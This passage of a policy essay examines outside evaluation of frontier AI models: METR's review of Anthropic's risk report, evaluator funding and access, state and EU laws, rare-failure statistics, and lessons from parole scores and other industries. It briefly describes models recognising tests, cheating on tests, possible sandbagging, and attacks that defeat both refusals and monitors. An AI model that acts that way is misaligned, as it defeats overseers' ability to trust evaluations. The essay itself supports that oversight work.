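METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public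 report understated the acceleration.

Both versions were literally accurate, but the public wording suggested that Anthropic knew whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1, and nobody could know that with this much uncertainty. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

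Anthropic announced its next decision in the prospectus it filed with the securities regulator while preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

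Two days later, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The prospectus may have included a clear statement because misleading investors there can bring legal penalties, which gave the company's lawyers reason to insist on one. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published a description of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that the model did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the description concerns a single model, while the statement in the prospectus concerns the pace of the whole company's research.

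There is a good argument for acting on expectations. By the time test scores show that research has sped up, the research is finished, and a company that waits for proof will take precautions too late. But nobody outside Anthropic can check its expectation. The company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it removed its forecasts, among other material, from METR's assessment. The admission was also less burdensome than it might have been, because meeting the threshold commits the company mainly to more monitoring, research and reporting.

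### How quickly the tests expire

Anthropic had to rely on trends and forecasts partly because its direct tests could no longer tell a strong model from a stronger one. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored close to the maximum. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence.

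The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly AI models' scores on a test can rise. It measures whether a model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game-like environment. It is not a safety test, but its dates are well documented. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

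GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when the testers used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The setup caused the 30-point difference, and the same thing can happen in a safety test. An evaluator who gives a model poor tools or too little time may report that it lacks a dangerous ability that a user with better tools may later discover.

Models also increasingly show signs of recognizing when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

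Evaluators can sometimes fill such gaps only by asking the developer. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR gave it a checklist of questions about whether the test results might be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence in the results. METR also had an AI system read the model's written reasoning, which revealed many cases of cheating on the tests and helped rule out deliberate underperformance. The written reasoning is stronger evidence than OpenAI's answers because METR could examine it directly.

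### Who pays and staffs the evaluators

A third-party evaluator is an organization outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its evidence. METR, the best known, is funded by donations but refuses them from employees of the leading AI companies. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Epoch AI, whose index Anthropic adapted, also depends on donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Donations mean that evaluators don't have to please the companies they review, though an evaluator with one very large donor depends on that donor instead.

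Evaluators depend on AI companies for access to models, which donors can't buy. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access to models and free use of them. Without this access, an evaluator can do little of its usual work, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers even if it takes none of their money. METR's record suggests that it is still willing to criticize them. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its staff have also spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and, with the research group Redwood Research, three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities in both.

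METR also helped to invent the safety frameworks, reviews how companies apply them, and advises the public bodies that might regulate those companies. It works with Britain's AI Security Institute, belongs to a consortium run by the American standards agency, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR probably has all these roles because few people have the necessary skills, but the overlap means that a mistaken assumption at METR could spread to both the companies and the regulators.

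Outside evaluators gained wider access in the autumn of 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and for outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea of giving evaluators the same access as employees. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive such access, and that the security-focused nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture would also act as evaluators. By then Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

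EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in a company they review or depend on it financially. Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatability is harder to achieve, because a second team would need the same confidential data from Anthropic to check METR's assessment.

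### What the law requires

By the end of 2026, four laws covered the developers of the most capable models, and METR had compiled a reference guide to them for staff at those companies. The laws differ most in how much they require from outsiders.

| Law | Dates | Main duties | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | The code of practice calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions |
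| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Developers must disclose how far outsiders took part |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No yearly independent audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar to California and New York | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |

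SB 53 made the voluntary frameworks a legal requirement for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework and follow it, and a breach can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but each developer decides which test results would indicate such a risk and how it will respond. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that sets itself strict rules therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little.

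SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, which was METR's concern in 2025. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but must describe the kind of information removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment would be similar in form, but METR is not a public authority.

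*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York has already opened registration for large developers and that a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The first audits are more than a year away, so nobody knows yet how strict they will be or whether enough qualified auditors exist.

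The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a test itself. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can comply. Companies that sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. Signing is optional, but companies that don't sign must satisfy the act in some other way.

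Governments also test models themselves. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and the two institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model in late 2024. In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" and renamed the institutes the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They obtained models through voluntary agreements with developers. The European AI Office has more legal power, because Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a model itself and demand access, including to the source code if necessary.

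International promises are looser. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

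### Who has resisted mandatory testing

California nearly required outside audits two years before Illinois did. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, not how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The objection about size has some merit, since a smaller model can be dangerous in a sensitive use. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies to the largest models but doesn't require an outside audit.

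Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. President Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Chan and Huamani write that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, which is one reason METR's assessment attracted so much attention.

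Anthropic supports outside evaluation but wants limits on what the government can do with the results. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

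The dispute over licensing is partly about who may choose the evaluator. A licensing system could exclude firms that are unqualified or friendly to developers, but it would take time to set up, and the few groups with the right skills might have to wait for permission to do work they already do. Without licensing, a developer could pick the least demanding evaluator. Anthropic conceded only that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's prospectus that it will accept evaluators in its offices but will not slow down unless its competitors do too.

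## What the history suggests for AI evaluations, and where the comparison fails

Several writers have treated risk scores as a warning about AI, mostly AI used in courts. The Center for Justice Innovation's *As AI Shapes the Future, Courts Can Learn from the Past* (2026) calls the scores a cautionary tale and advises courts to decide what they want a tool for before they adopt it. *A Line in the Sand*, by Adler, Antoine and Varshney, asks for a moratorium on any AI in criminal justice that would affect a person's liberty. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), discusses how outsiders should check AI developers, but draws its lessons from industries such as food, aviation and financial auditing. The comparison with parole and bail that follows, and the predictions that go with it, are inferences from the cases already described.

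### What the cases have in common

Officials usually adopted a risk score because critics were attacking their decisions, as in Illinois and at the federal parole board, and evidence that the score worked came later or not at all. Virginia was an exception, because legislators there mainly wanted to free prison beds. *Bail Reform and Risk Assessment* (2018) notes that bail tools spread despite complaints that their accuracy was exaggerated or unknown. Similarly, AI developers wrote their first safety frameworks before anyone could show that a test result predicted real harm, and legislatures have since built on those frameworks. If the pattern holds, the next American law to require outside testing of AI models will pass without a study showing that the required tests predict harm.

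The officials whose discretion a score would limit resisted it most. Parole boards refused the tables for decades, and many judges in Kentucky and Virginia ignored recommendations they disliked. But the federal parole board's members welcomed a grid that let them check their examiners' work. AI developers have reasons to react either way. A safety test limits their freedom to release a model, but a company that already runs such tests may like a law that makes its competitors run them too. OpenAI opposed California's bill for yearly audits. Anthropic supports outside evaluators but keeps the power to redact what they publish. Developers will probably accept testing but fight over its consequences. This prediction will be wrong if, by the end of 2028, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta publicly supports a law under which a failed outside test automatically blocks a release.

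Risk scores mostly went out of date slowly. When the failure rate among Illinois parolees fell, the 1938 table overstated everyone's risk but still ranked prisoners about as well as before. The Salient Factor Score kept its accuracy for more than a decade, and its researchers kept retesting it. AI tests can lose even the ability to rank models, as Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had by August 2026. By the end of 2027, more than half of the dangerous-ability tests that developers relied on in their 2026 reports will probably fail to distinguish a developer's newest model from the one before it.

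Control of the evidence mattered less in criminal justice than the argument over COMPAS suggests. Northpointe kept the COMPAS formula secret, but Wisconsin could still have compared the scores with later arrests. But to check an AI developer's claims, an outsider usually needs the developer's model, records and permission. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through METR's autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic had been more open earlier in the year, when it gave METR (2026) an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

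Congress dealt with a similar problem by requiring yearly public reviews of PATTERN, and those reviews exposed mistakes by the Justice Department. Illinois will require yearly audits of large AI developers from 2028. The first published audits will probably give conclusions without most of the results behind them. This prediction will be wrong if one of them lets an outsider recalculate its main finding.

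Scores given to officials as advice rarely changed much. The Dane County trial found no significant effect on jail or crime, and most Pennsylvania judges hardly noticed their tool. Scores had more effect when a rule attached consequences to them, as with the federal parole grid and the law on PATTERN's release credits. An AI safety framework also attaches consequences, but the developer writes them. Anthropic did not have to stop when it met its threshold for automated research. No leading developer is likely to announce before the end of 2027 that it abandoned a training run because a test result crossed a threshold in its own framework.

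Poor results rarely ended the use of a risk score. Illinois and Congress abolished the release decisions that parole scores had served, while bail scores outlasted both disappointing trials and the reformers who had promoted them. Iowa's legislature banned the Public Safety Assessment, but before anyone had measured its effects. Like the parole scores, a test that governs the public release of AI models could lose its purpose if developers kept their strongest models for internal use. Lawmakers could avoid this by covering internal use too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that American aviation regulators already oversee test flights of new aircraft. The legal duty to publish a safety framework should outlast individual AI tests. California's will probably still be in force at the end of 2030, unless a federal law overrides it.

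### When nothing has failed yet

Parole researchers could estimate failure rates by counting failures. In the 1970s, for example, they followed 424 people whose Salient Factor Scores put them in the poor band, and about 189 failed. That gave a failure rate of 45% for the group, accurate to within about five percentage points. Nobody can do this for the catastrophes that AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, because they are extremely rare or have never happened.

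An evaluator can still run many trials and see no failures. Suppose each trial is independent and fails with probability *p*. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a completely clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

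*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety staff use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that did not appear in any trial.

If the evaluator ran 424 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 140. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one. Even one in a million may be too high, because a service that handles ten million requests a day would then fail about ten times a day.

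*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to tests in which evaluators try to draw harmful answers from a model. One widely used set of 520 prompts is informative about common harms but almost useless for rare ones. A model that gave a harmful answer once in 100 prompts would pass the whole set only 0.5% of the time, but one that did so once in 1,000 would pass 59% of the time.

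The trials must also be independent, but prompts often are not, because test writers write many variations on a few templates. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. If the prompts come in families of 25 and answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

Aviation has long worked with much smaller risks, with a standard of one failure in a billion. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites that standard and adds that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for AI. Nobody could run the three billion clean trials that the rule of three would require. Engineers can instead combine safeguards that back each other up, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out the arithmetic. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million.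 About 3,000 clean trials of each would support the one-in-1,000 figure.

It is hard to establish that AI safeguards fail independently. A trick that gets past a model's own refusals may also get past a monitoring program built from the same model. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound that does not assume independence and depends on the total number of clean tests. With 3,000 clean tests of each of two safeguards, the bound is 3/6,000, or one in 2,000. Assuming independence gives one in a million, which makes the system look 500 times safer on the same evidence.

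### Why real use may differ from the trials

Even three million trials without a failure show only how a system behaves under the conditions tested. Kaur compared two common sets of test prompts with 9,089 questions from real users. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' questions. The comparison covers ordinary use, so it doesn't show how well the prompts match what attackers do. A fixed list of prompts cannot reproduce the way attackers learn from each refusal and keep trying until something works.

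A model may also behave differently if it recognizes the test. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that a deceptive system could look for features that occur only in the test environment. More trials of the same kind would not help, because the model could recognize those too. A prisoner might also behave well to impress the parole board, but researchers measured failure after release, when he had less reason to pretend.

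A failure can also spread further with AI models than it did with parole. One man's parole violation had little effect on whether the next man would fail, but copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so an attacker who finds a request that defeats one copy can probably use it on the others.

Evaluators have better ways to study rare failures than running millions of random trials. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) searched two simulated environments for situations likely to cause failures, and found them with 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples than random testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how often a model might fail across billions of requests by extrapolating from a much smaller test set. The forecast relies on future requests resembling past ones, which is least certain when a model gains new abilities or attackers find new methods.

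A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret unless the evaluator knows how good the search is. Kaur suggests testing it on one model known to be dangerous and one known to be acceptable. Suppose the search succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the search instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by only a third.

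Many AI safety evaluations avoid the rule of three by testing whether a model has a dangerous ability, which one working demonstration can show. But a catastrophe also requires someone to misuse the ability and every safeguard to fail. Nobody has records from which to calculate how often that would happen, so evaluators can't match their results to a rate of harm, as Burgess's table matched points to violation rates.

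### A tested party that can change the product

The Intercept interviewed a man named Campbell, whom Kentucky's bail tool rated a moderate risk at 29. He had nonviolent theft and drug charges on his record and no official address in the county where he lived. He couldn't change his past before the next assessment, but an AI developer can retrain its model after a bad result. Retraining may remove the danger, or it may only teach the model to pass that test. PATTERN has a milder form of this problem, since prisoners can improve their scores by finishing courses that might not change their behavior.

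Retraining is also one reason evaluation results go out of date so quickly. Researchers needed years to see that the 1938 Illinois table had become obsolete. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. METR's judgment of the models Anthropic was using on 15 July 2026 came out almost four months later, in November. But an evaluator can run the same model thousands of times, whereas a parole board could release a prisoner only once to see what he did.

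Mistakes also harm different people, since a mistaken high score could keep someone in jail, while wrongly failing an AI model delays a company's product. This makes a strict cut-off easier to justify for AI. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. This regulator would need 9,204 trials without a harmful answer to accept that the model's rate of harmful answers is one in 2,000 and not one in 1,000. A parole board that required such strong evidence of safety would have released almost nobody.

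The balance of power between tester and tested is also different. Eric Loomis could not find out how Northpointe had calculated his scores, while judges and prosecutors had the report. An AI developer usually knows more about its model than the evaluator does, and can afford lawyers. The safeguards that defence lawyers demanded for bail scores protected the person being tested, but AI evaluations need more protection for the tester.

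### Drugs, aircraft and bonds

Drug approval, aviation certification and credit ratings may be better guides for AI evaluations than parole, because they also involve companies with products to sell.

Drug approval in the United States puts the burden of proof on the seller, who must produce evidence before selling a drug. According to Brundage and colleagues, approval before sale became mandatory only after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. No parole case shows how a legislature comes to impose that duty on an industry. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests drug regulation as a model for controlling AI development in stages. The comparison is weak in one respect, because an approved drug keeps the same formula, while a developer may change an AI model several times a year.

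AI developers run most of the tests of their own models, and even METR had to rely on Anthropic's scores for the unreleased ones. The history of parole offers little guidance on this, because prisoners did not calculate their own risk scores. Aviation shows the danger of letting a manufacturer certify its own product. The American regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts before two of the aircraft crashed and killed 346 people.

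Credit ratings best show how money can influence an evaluator. A company that issues bonds usually pays the agency that rates them, so a harsh agency risks losing customers. Financial auditors have the same incentive to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Prisoners did not pay for their scores or choose who calculated them. If AI developers choose and pay the auditors that Illinois requires, credit ratings will be a better guide to those audits than parole is.

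Parole and bail remain a better guide than aircraft certification to what happens when officials may ignore a result. A judge could usually disregard a score, and an AI developer can rewrite its safety framework, but an airline can't carry passengers in an uncertified aircraft. Researchers have also run randomized tests of whether risk scores changed decisions, which are useful because much of AI policy assumes that evaluation results will do so.

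### Which remedies the record supports

The history strongly supports independent validation. Singh and his co-authors found that studies by a tool's designers reported much better results than other studies, and outside reviewers exposed racial differences in PATTERN's predictions. An independent AI evaluator cannot compare test results with catastrophes, but can repeat the tests and check whether they detect a model known to be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, so many could not examine a model before release. They propose a nonprofit body, with standards approved by the government, to audit the auditors. It would help only if its staff could see the same evidence as the auditors.

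Published methods would have let Loomis check the calculation of his score. But they do little to improve decisions, since the tool used in the Dane County court had a public formula and no measurable benefit. Publishing an AI test also lets developers train on its questions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers to compare public tests with private ones. Keeping the tests private narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most tests, but widened it on a few. The paper presents this as a hypothesis because the market and its customers were artificial.

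Evaluators can publish their sample sizes and results while keeping the questions secret. Kaur reviewed nine reports by AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Anthropic's report on its older Claude 2 model shows why these details matter. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers had collected five answers to each prompt, and Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. It could have included that number with almost no effort and without revealing any secrets.

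Expiry dates address the failure Illinois discovered with its 1938 table. A fixed date makes sense for a parole scale but is too slow for AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a finding lapse automatically when one of its stated assumptions stops being true, for example because the developer changed the model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic meant its safety argument to cover future models within a stated scope. This saves work on minor updates, but someone other than the developer should decide when a model falls outside the scope.

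An expiry rule must also specify what happens after an evaluation expires. The Justice Department kept using PATTERN's unsound weights for about 15 months, partly because it had no replacement ready. When an AI evaluation expires, the safest default is for the developer to stop expanding the model's use until someone has tested the model again. Developers will dislike this, especially if evaluators are scarce.

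Written overrides have worked only when someone checked them. Federal parole examiners needed a colleague's approval to depart from the grid. Kentucky's judges only had to say "flight risk" by phone, and the state law's effect on release soon disappeared. A developer that releases a model despite a worrying result should have to record the reasons, name the person responsible and send the record to a regulator within days. Regulators could later compare those reasons with what the model did, which is the record-keeping Glaser wanted from parole boards.

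The history of parole supports incident reporting the least, because police and courts already recorded parolees' failures. But incident reporting may matter most for AI, since no one else collects the outcomes. California and New York require developers to report critical incidents, but these should be too rare to produce useful statistics. Near misses are more common. If a safeguard stops a dangerous action once in 10,000 sessions, a service with a million sessions will record about 100 cases, enough to show whether the rate is rising. Brundage and colleagues say near misses are often early signs of later failures, but this is untested for AI.

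The number of reported incidents, like the number of arrests, will depend partly on how closely people look. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more near misses than one that barely monitors them, so ranking companies by reported incidents would make the careful one seem more dangerous. Regulators would need to know how much each company monitors before they could compare them. Adler and colleagues caution that standards do not take effect on their own, and a reporting rule will achieve little if the agency receiving the reports has nobody to read them.
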